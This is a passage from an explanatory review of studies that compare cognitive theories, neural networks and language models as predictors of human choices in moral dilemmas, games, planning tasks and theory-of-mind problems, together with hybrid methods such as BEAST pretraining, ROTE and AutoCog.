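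They tried the method on 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about which of two groups of pedestrians a self-driving car should kill. Their theory gave each type of person or animal a value and added up the values on each side. It then subtracted a penalty from a side's total if saving that side required the car to swerve, and another if the pedestrians on that side were crossing illegally.

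The theory's prediction was furthest from the raw data on a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans, and both the theory and the network predicted a share in that range. Sampling error can hardly explain so large a difference, so the answers may have been recorded incorrectly. Either way, changing the theory to fit this result would have been a mistake.

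The largest disagreements between the theory and the network were more useful. In these dilemmas, the car could continue and kill a person crossing illegally, or swerve and kill an animal crossing legally. In the theory, the penalties for crossing illegally and for swerving together outweighed the person's higher value, so it predicted that most people would let the person die. Most people chose to save the person, as the network predicted. Agrawal and colleagues then added a rule to the theory that favours humans over animals regardless of the other circumstances.

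Four rounds of such repairs raised the theory's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, equal to the network's. The improvement is small, but the repairs also suggested effects that the researchers could test on new people. In one preregistered experiment, participants choosing between saving a human and saving a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans. Another experiment mostly confirmed that people are more lenient towards children who cross illegally alone than towards those who do so with an adult.

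### Gaps that the network shares

The method can't find a gap that the network shares. If 70% of people would brake and both models predict 50%, comparing the models won't reveal the error. In the Moral Machine data, a table of the most common answer to each dilemma was right 80.4% of the time, 3.6 percentage points more than the network. The researchers scored the table on the same answers they had used to build it, which inflated the difference by an unknown amount.

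The network's inputs also described only the dilemma, so it could not capture how answers differ by age or country. A correction to a model, such as the fixed rate of mistakes in the mixture of theories for risky choice, may apply only to the people in the data.

### A planner for four-in-a-row

Moral dilemmas need no planning, but researchers have also applied the same method to a planning model. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) models how people play a larger version of tic-tac-toe, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and the first to get four in a row wins. Collins and colleagues based their Expert Gamer on this model.

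The model scores a position by counting patterns, such as three pieces in a line with room for a fourth, and adding up their weights. It then searches ahead, always extending the sequence of moves that looks best so far. Suppose Black has two possible moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model extends the first with White's possible replies and finds one that lowers the score to 0.3. White would choose that reply, so the first move is now worth 0.3, and the model extends the second next.

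The model can make humanlike mistakes because it adds random noise to the scores, discards low-scoring moves without examining them further (pruning), and overlooks some patterns at random on each turn. When van Opheusden and colleagues fitted it separately to each of 40 people, it predicted 40.8% of the held-out moves. They also compared it with 22 alternative models, so they had probably already fixed its obvious faults.

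In *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning*, Kuperwajs, Schütt and Ma (2023) looked for the remaining ones in 82.8 million moves from people playing the game against a computer in a mobile app. They trained 25 networks of different sizes, stopping when larger ones brought no real improvement. On held-out games, the best network predicted 41.7% of people's moves, while the planner, with one set of parameters for all players, predicted 34.9%.

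After the first few moves, most positions occurred only once in the data, so the planner's raw errors revealed little. Many were cases in which someone had simply missed an immediate win. Kuperwajs and colleagues instead sorted positions by how much the planner and the network disagreed, and inspected the most extreme ones by hand. They found three failures:

| What people do that the planner missed | Repair | Effect on predictions |
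|---|---|---|
| Open in a corner, especially the top left | Extra value for corners on the first move | Slight improvement |
| Block an opponent who is about to win | A weight for the opponent's immediate threats | Largest improvement |
| Build or block lines of three at the edge that can't become four | Count these "phantom" patterns too | No further improvement |

The second failure came from the way the planner's scoring and pruning interacted. A blocking move often creates no pattern for the player who makes it, so the planner gave it a low score and pruned it before the search could reveal that every other move lost the game. Scoring and pruning each seemed reasonable alone, so the researchers think they probably wouldn't have found the problem without the network.

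Even so, the best version of the planner closed only about a tenth of the gap in log-likelihood between the original planner and the network. Some of the remaining gap may come from pooling all the players. For any position, a network can predict a blend of beginners' and experts' moves, while a planner with one set of parameters represents only one kind of player. Like the planner, the network receives only the current position, so its results can't show whether information about the player, the earlier moves or the time taken would improve predictions.

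Planning models can also leave out how people represent the task, an omission that is harder to find by comparing predictions. In their review *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies assume people work with a complete and fixed representation of the task. Some newer experiments suggest that people simplify a problem before they start planning. If they do, a planner could have the right goals and search depth and still predict badly, because it is solving a different problem from the one the person has in mind.

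### When the difficulty changes from game to game

A theory can also go wrong by using the same parameters in every situation. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, tested this on 2,416 games in which two people each choose one of two options at the same time. The following example shows one player's payoffs:

| | Other player chooses C | Other player chooses D |
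|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 10 | 40 |
| Choose B | 30 | 12 |

A level-1 player assumes that the other player chooses at random. The average payoff is then 25 for A and 21 for B, so the level-1 player chooses A. A level-2 player assumes that the other player is at level 1. If the other player always gets a higher payoff from C than from D, the level-2 player expects C and chooses B.

The theories that Zhu and colleagues tested combine such reasoning with the Boltzmann formula. The researchers then let small networks set some of the parameters separately for each game. They measured completeness on a scale where random guessing scores 0% and an unrestricted network scores 100%:

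| Theory | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice | 22% |
| Level-1 reasoning with fixed noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with noise that varies by game | 96% |
| The same, with depth of reasoning also varying by game | 97% |

Most of what the fixed theories missed was variation in how noisy people's choices were. Letting the depth of reasoning vary as well added only one percentage point. Choices were noisier in games that were harder to work out, such as those where finding the equilibrium took more steps of reasoning or the options involved awkward trade-offs.

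A theory fitted under one set of conditions can mispredict choices under another if β changes. Suppose one option is worth 5 points more than the other. If β is 0.5 in easy games, 92% of people choose the better option. If β is 0.1 in hard games, only 62% do. A theory fitted to the easy games would predict 92% for the hard games too, even if it had the right payoffs and the right kind of reasoning. Zhu and colleagues combined the features of difficult games into an index and tested it on 500 new games with new participants. People took longer over games that scored higher on the index and were less certain of their choices, though both correlations were weak (0.23 and 0.24).

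Planning depth may vary more in tasks that require longer plans. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes an experiment in which people collected gems in problems that required one to eight steps of planning. At every level, people's initial plans best matched those of a planner that looked exactly as far ahead as the problem required. A planner with a fixed depth would miss this adjustment.

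### Language models with the right effects and the wrong errors

A learned model's omissions are harder to list because nobody wrote down what the model contains, so researchers can only test its behaviour. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave text versions of 13 psychology tasks to 54 open-weight language models and compared the results with published human data. These general-purpose models had no special training on psychology experiments, so the results don't apply directly to Centaur.

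In the 2-back test, participants see letters one at a time and report whether each matches the letter two places earlier. Some letters are lures that match a different recent position. Lures fool both people and language models more often than ordinary letters do, but the models also reported matches for 33% of ordinary letters, compared with 7% for people. A researcher who checked only the effect of lures would miss this difference.

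Conflict between a word and its colour in the Stroop task also affected the models more than people, raising people's error rate by 5 percentage points and the models' by 37. Larger models may be more humanlike on one task but no better on another. The difference from people on the Stroop task was small and uncertain among the nine models with at least 27 billion parameters, but these models still gave more false alarms than people on the 2-back test.

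The models' stated confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher confidence about 71% of the time for people and 57% for the models (50% would be chance). But the probabilities the models assigned to the possible answers distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as people's confidence did. A researcher who simulates people using a language model's stated confidence may miss the information in these probabilities.

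None of the human participants took the text versions of these tasks. In the 2-back test, for example, the earlier letters stayed in the models' input, while people had to remember them. Some of the differences between the models and people may come from the format, although having the letters in the input should have made false alarms less likely.

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied how language models choose moves in four-in-a-row. They collected the written reasoning of 14 models and used another language model to extract every sequence of moves considered in that reasoning. On average, the models looked between 1.0 and 3.5 moves ahead, compared with the 4 to 6 that van Opheusden and colleagues had estimated for people.

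Those figures are not strictly comparable, because Chen and colleagues read the models' depth from text while van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's depth from their choices. The human estimate also falls if the planner stops searching once further search is unlikely to change its decision. Comparing planners gives stronger evidence of a difference. Chen and colleagues fitted one planner that used all the moves a language model had considered and another that used only the position after its own next move. The second planner predicted the language models' choices better in every case, whereas the planner that searches ahead had predicted people's choices better.

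In three models, the researchers also deleted parts of the written reasoning and let the model choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the decision in 32% to 60% of cases. When they restored only the text about that move's immediate consequences, the rate fell to between 2.5% and 4.5%. Restoring the deeper analysis made almost no further difference, so the models had written long plans that hardly affected their choices.

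Chen and colleagues had these language models play to win, not predict or imitate people. People improve at this game partly by planning further ahead, while the language models that won more often were those that considered more alternatives for their next move. Anyone who uses such a model as a stand-in for an experienced player would therefore miss an important part of how people improve.

### What both kinds usually leave out

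Many models leave out learning and treat a person as the same from the first trial to the last. Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play four-in-a-row over five sessions, and their average rating rose by 90 points. On the usual rating scale, a player who improved that much would be expected to score about 63% against their earlier self. The researchers attributed 46 of the points to overlooking fewer patterns and 36 to planning further ahead. A planner or network fitted to the first session would describe the same players less accurately by the fifth.

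People also adapt to a machine partner, as Carroll and colleagues saw in Overcooked, while the clones stayed the same.

**Individual differences.** A model can predict a group's average accurately without predicting what each member will do. In the matrix game above, if half the players are at level 1 and half at level 2, a prediction that 50% will choose A is correct but doesn't help predict the next player's choice. Zhu and colleagues modelled differences between games but not between people. In four-in-a-row, differences in planning depth, how often players overlooked patterns and how well they judged positions explained 57% of the variation in playing strength. Unlike Maia-2, most of the networks and planners here have no input for a person's skill.

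**Response times.** Most models predict what someone will choose but not how long they will take, although computers can easily record response times. To predict them in four-in-a-row, van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule that stops the search when searching further is unlikely to change the decision. The predicted and actual times then correlated at 0.35 on average. In their 2026 review, Kuperwajs and colleagues describe a study of 12.5 million online chess games in which players spent longer on positions where planning was more useful. The effect was larger for stronger players. Response times could therefore help distinguish a careful decision from a guess when both led to the same move.

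**Habits.** Researchers usually interpret results from the two-step task as evidence that people mix planning with habit. According to the review, this evidence is disputed because someone who plans with a wrong idea of the task can appear to be acting out of habit. If habits do play a part, the two kinds of model will err in opposite directions when rewards change. A pure planning model given the new rewards predicts that people will switch at once, while a network that has learned their old routine predicts that they will carry on. People may take longer to switch the more they have practised, because behaviour tends to become more habitual with training.

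## Do combinations of the two keep both accuracy and robustness?

Planners and networks can err in opposite directions when rewards change, so combining them is an obvious remedy. A successful combination would predict as well as the network in familiar conditions and as well as the planner after a change. Sun and colleagues came close in 2021 by switching between two finished predictors of behaviour on the road. Other researchers build the theory into a single model through its training data, its way of interpreting behaviour, or the form of what it learns.

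### Training a network on a theory's choices

A theory can predict choices between gambles that nobody has faced, so Bourgin and colleagues used one to pretrain a network. They generated about 100,000 gambles like those in the 2015 choice competition and used BEAST to predict how often people would choose each option. They trained the network to reproduce these predictions, then fine-tuned it on real choices in very small steps, so that it would adjust to the human data without losing what it had learned from BEAST. They call the network's state before fine-tuning a cognitive model prior.

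The table gives errors on the competition's test problems, where 1 again means a typical miss of ten percentage points.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Network trained only on the competition's human data | 7.39 |
| BEAST | 0.99 |
| Machine learning with BEAST's components and prediction as inputs | 0.70 |
| Network trained on BEAST's choices, then on human data | 0.53 |

Pretraining a network on a cognitive model's predictions helps less as the amount of human data grows. Bourgin and colleagues compared networks with and without this pretraining on their own collection of 13,000 problems. With 1% of the training data, the pretrained network had an error of 1.6, compared with 3.9 for the network without pretraining. With all of the training data, the errors were 0.945 and 0.947, respectively.

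These tests all used new gambles from a familiar problem space. Thomas and colleagues' comparison of online workers and students is more demanding because the people changed. They trained two networks on online choices, and the one first trained on choices simulated from the theory predicted both groups better. The theory therefore improved both accuracy and transfer.

But BEAST alone predicted the students' choices better than either of these networks. If the network began close to BEAST, then fine-tuning it on online workers' choices made it worse at predicting students. BEAST's designers developed it with laboratory data, so the network may have learned something specific to students from BEAST's simulated choices. Some of the improvement in transfer may come from that information rather than from the theory's structure.

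### Starting from optimal behaviour

Few tasks that require planning have a theory as good as BEAST, but a computer can often work out the best behaviour. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, assume only that people generally act closer to optimally than at random. They start their model of people from optimal behaviour, so it only has to learn from human data how people fall short. They report that such models need far less human data and generalise to new environments. Machines that use them also often cooperate better with people than machines that use models built from human data alone.

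This method could predict poorly in new settings where people often miss the best move. Suppose the starting point gives the best move a probability of 0.95 and counts as much as ten recorded choices. In a familiar kitchen, people made the best move in 54 of 90 recorded choices, so the combined estimate is (9.5 + 54) / 100, or 0.64. In a new kitchen with no recordings, the estimate returns to 0.95 unless the model has learned a correction that also applies there. The method should therefore transfer well where people are close to optimal. Beginners were not close to optimal in the unfamiliar board games that Collins and colleagues studied, and the stronger planners predicted them less accurately.

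### Training on many kinds of simulated person

A single theory may also be too narrow because people differ. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate several kinds of decision-maker. The setting is a criminal trial based on records from the Old Bailey in London. The model plays the court, receives evidence over three rounds and gives a probability that the defendant is guilty.

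Each kind of decision-maker follows an equation. One of them, Grether's model, can be written in terms of odds:

new odds of guilt = (strength of evidence)^β × (old odds of guilt)^α

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely it would be if the defendant were guilty than if they were innocent. The β here is different from the β in the Boltzmann formula. Suppose the old odds of guilt are 1 to 4, a 20% chance, and the evidence has a strength of 8. If α and β are both 1, the equation is Bayes' rule, and the chance of guilt rises to 67%. If α stays at 1 but β is 0.5, the court underreacts to the evidence and puts the chance at only 41%.

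Large language models could follow such equations when a prompt described them, but small ones were unreliable. Cheng and colleagues therefore trained three small models by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the stated belief came to the equation's answer. One version of each model trained on a mixture of equations and faced new parameter values. Another trained only on Grether's model and faced other equations. These are the average gaps between the stated and correct probabilities:

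| Model | New parameters, before training | New parameters, after | New equations, before training | New equations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 0.237 | 0.175 | 0.281 | 0.226 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 0.266 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.280 | 0.232 | 0.255 | 0.183 |

Both tests are easier than they appear. In the first, the mixed training drew α and β from between 0 and 2, which covers all the "new" test values for Grether's model. About half of the test values for the other equations also fell within their training ranges. In the second, one of the "new" equations was Bayes' rule, which is Grether's model with both parameters set to 1, a value within the training range. The models transferred best to Bayes' rule and worst to motivated updating, in which people trade accuracy against keeping a belief they favour. Motivated updating is the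 least like the equation they had trained on.

The correct answers in these tests came from equations, not from people. Cheng and colleagues compared language models with real verdicts, but didn't give the models this training. They fitted Grether's model to the verdicts in each court session and put the fitted parameters in the prompt. With these prompts, stronger language models matched roughly 5 to 9 percentage points more verdicts than with prompts that described a persona. The parameters came from the verdicts of the same sessions, which may have given the equation prompts an advantage.

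### Using a language model to suggest goals

Inverse planning normally requires a modeller to list the possible goals in advance. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) uses a language model to list them instead. In the paper's main task, someone looking for lunch starts within sight of an open Chinese restaurant. The person walks on until they can see whether a Japanese restaurant is open, then turns back and eats Chinese food.

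The inference has four steps, illustrated here with three hypotheses and invented probabilities:

1. The language model proposes hypotheses about what the person wants. Each starts with a probability of one third.
2. It estimates how likely each action would be under each hypothesis. Walking away from the Chinese restaurant gets 0.9 if the person prefers Japanese food, 0.05 if they prefer Chinese and 0.5 if they don't mind.
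3. Ordinary code multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the matching estimate and rescales the results to sum to one.
4. The method repeats steps 2 and 3 for the next action. If the Japanese restaurant is closed, turning back gets 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5. If it is open, turning back gets 0.05, 0.9 and 0.5.

| Hypothesis | After walking away | After turning back from a closed restaurant | After turning back from an open one |
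|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers Japanese, then Chinese | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Prefers Chinese | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Doesn't mind | 0.34 | 0.23 | 0.74 |

The person moves the same way in both cases, but the movements support different conclusions. The model predicts tomorrow's lunch by averaging the hypotheses' predictions. If the Japanese restaurant was closed today and both restaurants are open tomorrow, the model predicts with probability 0.77 that the person will head for the Japanese one. A model that had only learned to repeat the last choice would predict Chinese food.

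Gelpí and colleagues used 20 hypotheses. When the restaurant was closed, their method gave the correct order of preferences a probability of 48%, compared with 1% when the same language model estimated the probabilities directly. Doing the arithmetic in code helped some of the smaller language models most. Across ten journeys, the best version's answers correlated at 0.94 with those of an exact Bayesian calculation. The task had no human participants.

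The combined method's good average on another test can mislead, because the method was more accurate than people on some types of question and much less accurate on others. The questions ask which object someone searching a flat is looking for. People answered 74.0% correctly, the combined method 67.5% and GPT-4 alone 34.0%. When the searcher's beliefs had just changed, the method scored 80.4% and people 65.0%, but when the searcher had a false belief, the method scored 46.6% and people 76.7%.

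*AutoToM* also automates the choice of what to include in the model of the person, such as beliefs, goals or earlier events. It starts with a small model and adds parts while its conclusions remain uncertain. In one example, a monkey damages a florist's roses, and the question is whether the florist knows. A model without her actions gives each answer a probability of 0.5. Adding that she is arranging the roses and wants to make a beautiful bouquet raises the probability that she thinks they are fresh to 0.97.

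The rule for accepting a model rewards certainty and penalises extra parts but doesn't check the model against further behaviour, so a model that is confidently wrong can pass. The method answered 80.9% of questions correctly across five sets of stories, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o alone and 82.7% when researchers specified the models by hand. This suggests that a language model can largely replace researchers in adapting an inverse planner to a new domain. The questions were about characters in generated stories, though, so the scores don't measure how well the method predicts real people.

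### Representing a routine as a program

Neither method is well suited to someone who is just following a routine. In *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, Laidlaw and Dragan handle habits with a distribution over whole policies. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead represent a routine as a short computer program. Their method, ROTE, shows a language model about 20 steps of someone's behaviour and has it write 30 programs that might explain it, such as "walk left until you reach a wall, then walk right".

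Each program predicts one action at a time, and the method allows for occasional departures:

P(action | program) = 1 − ε if the program predicts that action

P(action | program) = ε / (number of actions − 1) otherwise

With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, a correct prediction scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.02. The method multiplies these scores, so after 20 steps a program with 18 correct predictions is about 91,000 times as probable as one with 15, if their prior probabilities were equal. The priors may differ, because each is the probability that the language model assigned to the program's text. The method then weights each program's next prediction by the program's final probability.

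Jha and colleagues first tested this on grid-world characters controlled by ten programs written by hand. Some characters patrolled the walls, and others searched for coloured blocks. ROTE had no access to the programs, but it is built on the assumption that behaviour comes from programs like these, so the test favoured it.

The human study partly has the same bias. Ten people acted out the same ten scripts from descriptions, without seeing the code. When predicting several moves ahead, ROTE was right 30% to 33% of the time, depending on how it processed the scene. A language model asked directly for predictions scored 18%, and AutoToM scored 16%. Random guessing among six actions would score 17%, so both alternatives performed at about chance level. ROTE also beat behaviour cloning by a statistically significant margin, but the cloning network had apparently trained only on the scripted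 characters.

AutoToM may also have been at a disadvantage. Jha and colleagues ran it with three language models much smaller than GPT-4o, and it scored zero with two of them, which suggests it failed to produce usable answers.

Another 25 people tried to predict the same players' moves, and ROTE was about as accurate as they were overall. It did better than they did on some repetitive routines and worse on tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A program may therefore represent habits well, including braking where a speed camera used to be, but be less suitable when people are pursuing a goal.

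To test transfer, Jha and colleagues gave ROTE observations of a character in one layout, then used the programs it had generated to predict the character's moves in another. ROTE's accuracy fell but remained higher than the other methods'. All the characters in this test were scripted. A person might drop or change a routine when the layout changes, but the study did not test this.

### Searching for theories that people can read

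ROTE writes programs about one individual. A language model can also write programs meant to describe people in general, as theories that psychologists can read and check. GeCCo, which Milena Rmus and colleagues introduced in 2025, searches for such theories using choices researchers have already recorded.

Part of the difficulty is checking the code, because an error in it could make a theory appear to fit much better than it does. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) compares GeCCo with a newer method, DisCo, on planning, learning and memory tasks. In GeCCo, the language model writes the code that calculates how well its own theory fits. The comparison therefore checks that this calculation agrees with the theory's predictions, and it excludes runs that ended with an invalid model from its fit statistics.

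AutoCog also collects new data. In *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) gave it two existing theories of how people choose between products rated by experts of varying reliability. In each cycle, language models design experiments for which the current theories predict different results, and 25 people recruited online take part in each experiment. The system simulates both theories, compares the simulations with the results and rewrites the theory that fits worse.

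In the first run, the experts gave simple yes-or-no ratings. After five cycles and 250 participants, the best theory was that participants weight each expert by the expert's reliability raised to a power that differs from participant to participant. If the power is 0, all experts count equally. If it is 1, an expert who is right 90% of the time counts 1.5 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time. If it is 10, the better expert counts 58 times as much, so the participant almost ignores the other. The theory thus includes three older theories as special cases.

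Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theory on people's choices from a study more than a decade old, which used different participants and products but the same task. Its predictions of the share of people who would choose each option were typically off by about 19 percentage points, compared with 23 for the best older theory. That error was about twice the ten points it had reached on AutoCog's own experiments, so the theory transferred better than the older ones but still lost a lot of accuracy.

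A second run used ratings on a scale and led to a theory in which extra points matter less when a rating is already high. If value follows the square root of the rating, for example, going from 0 to 1 adds 1.00 and going from 4 to 5 adds 0.24. In a preregistered study with new participants, people chose the option with the advantage at the low end 58% of the time, while a theory without this effect predicts 50%. The theory also predicts that a difference matters less when all the ratings are raised by the same amount. Support for this was weaker, with the effect falling by 2.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.3 to 6.1).

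### From simulated participants to real ones

If Centaur could replace the participants, a search could run for many more cycles, but Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's simulated behaviour sometimes differs from people's. Theories found this way might therefore describe only Centaur. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) ran AutoCog for 25 cycles on Centaur's choices and tested the resulting theories on the ten human experiments from the second AutoCog run.

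The best theory from this search had a mean squared error of 0.021, or an error of roughly 14 percentage points. In this theory, people consult experts from most to least reliable and stop if one of them shows a large enough difference. If none does, they add up the weighted ratings. The two theories that AutoCog had found with people both scored 0.018, but it had used these same ten experiments to find them. A theory found without any new human data therefore predicted people almost as well as theories tailored to the test data.

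The two starting theories scored 0.110 and 0.161. They were easy to beat because both ignore the size of differences in ratings. There is no score for Centaur's own predictions on the ten experiments, so it isn't clear whether turning its behaviour into a theory made the predictions more or less accurate.

Jagadish and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can still be useful here, because it only has to show which of two theories is closer to human behaviour. They recommend switching to real participants once the remaining theories make similar predictions or the experiments move away from the simulator's training data. The task avoided Centaur's known weaknesses. It was similar to one in Centaur's training data, and each choice was independent of the last, so a tendency to rely on past choices could do little harm. The result also comes from a single run.

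### Evidence from people and running costs

| Combination | Hardest change tested with human data | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained first on BEAST's choices | From online workers to students | About 100,000 simulated gambles before training |
| Language model trained on belief equations | None | Reinforcement learning on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters |
| Language model with inverse planning | None | About 30 calls to a language model per question for AutoToM, or 20 per observed action with 20 hypotheses |
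| ROTE | None: people acted out the scripts in one setting | 30 programs for each person observed |
| AutoCog with people | A much older study with other participants | About $200 in basic pay for 250 people, plus language-model use |
| AutoCog with Centaur | From simulated participants to people | About 24 hours on one powerful graphics processor, plus language-model use |

Only the first row lets us compare a combination with both a theory alone and a network alone after conditions changed. The combination predicted both groups of people better than an ordinary network did, but BEAST alone still predicted the students better. The hybrid that won the 2018 competition beat both theories and networks. Both results are about gambles, for which researchers already had an unusually good theory. AutoCog's theories beat older theories on new human data, but Jagadish and colleagues did not compare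 them with a network trained on the same choices, so the theories may be less accurate than a network in exchange for being readable.

The computation each method needs also limits where it could be used. A self-driving car needs new predictions several times a second, so it can't make 30 calls to a language model for each one. ROTE is slow at first but can then run its programs for many steps with almost no computation, so it suits a household robot that sees the same person every day. The pretrained network and AutoCog's theories need little computation from the start, because nearly all of it is done before anyone uses them.
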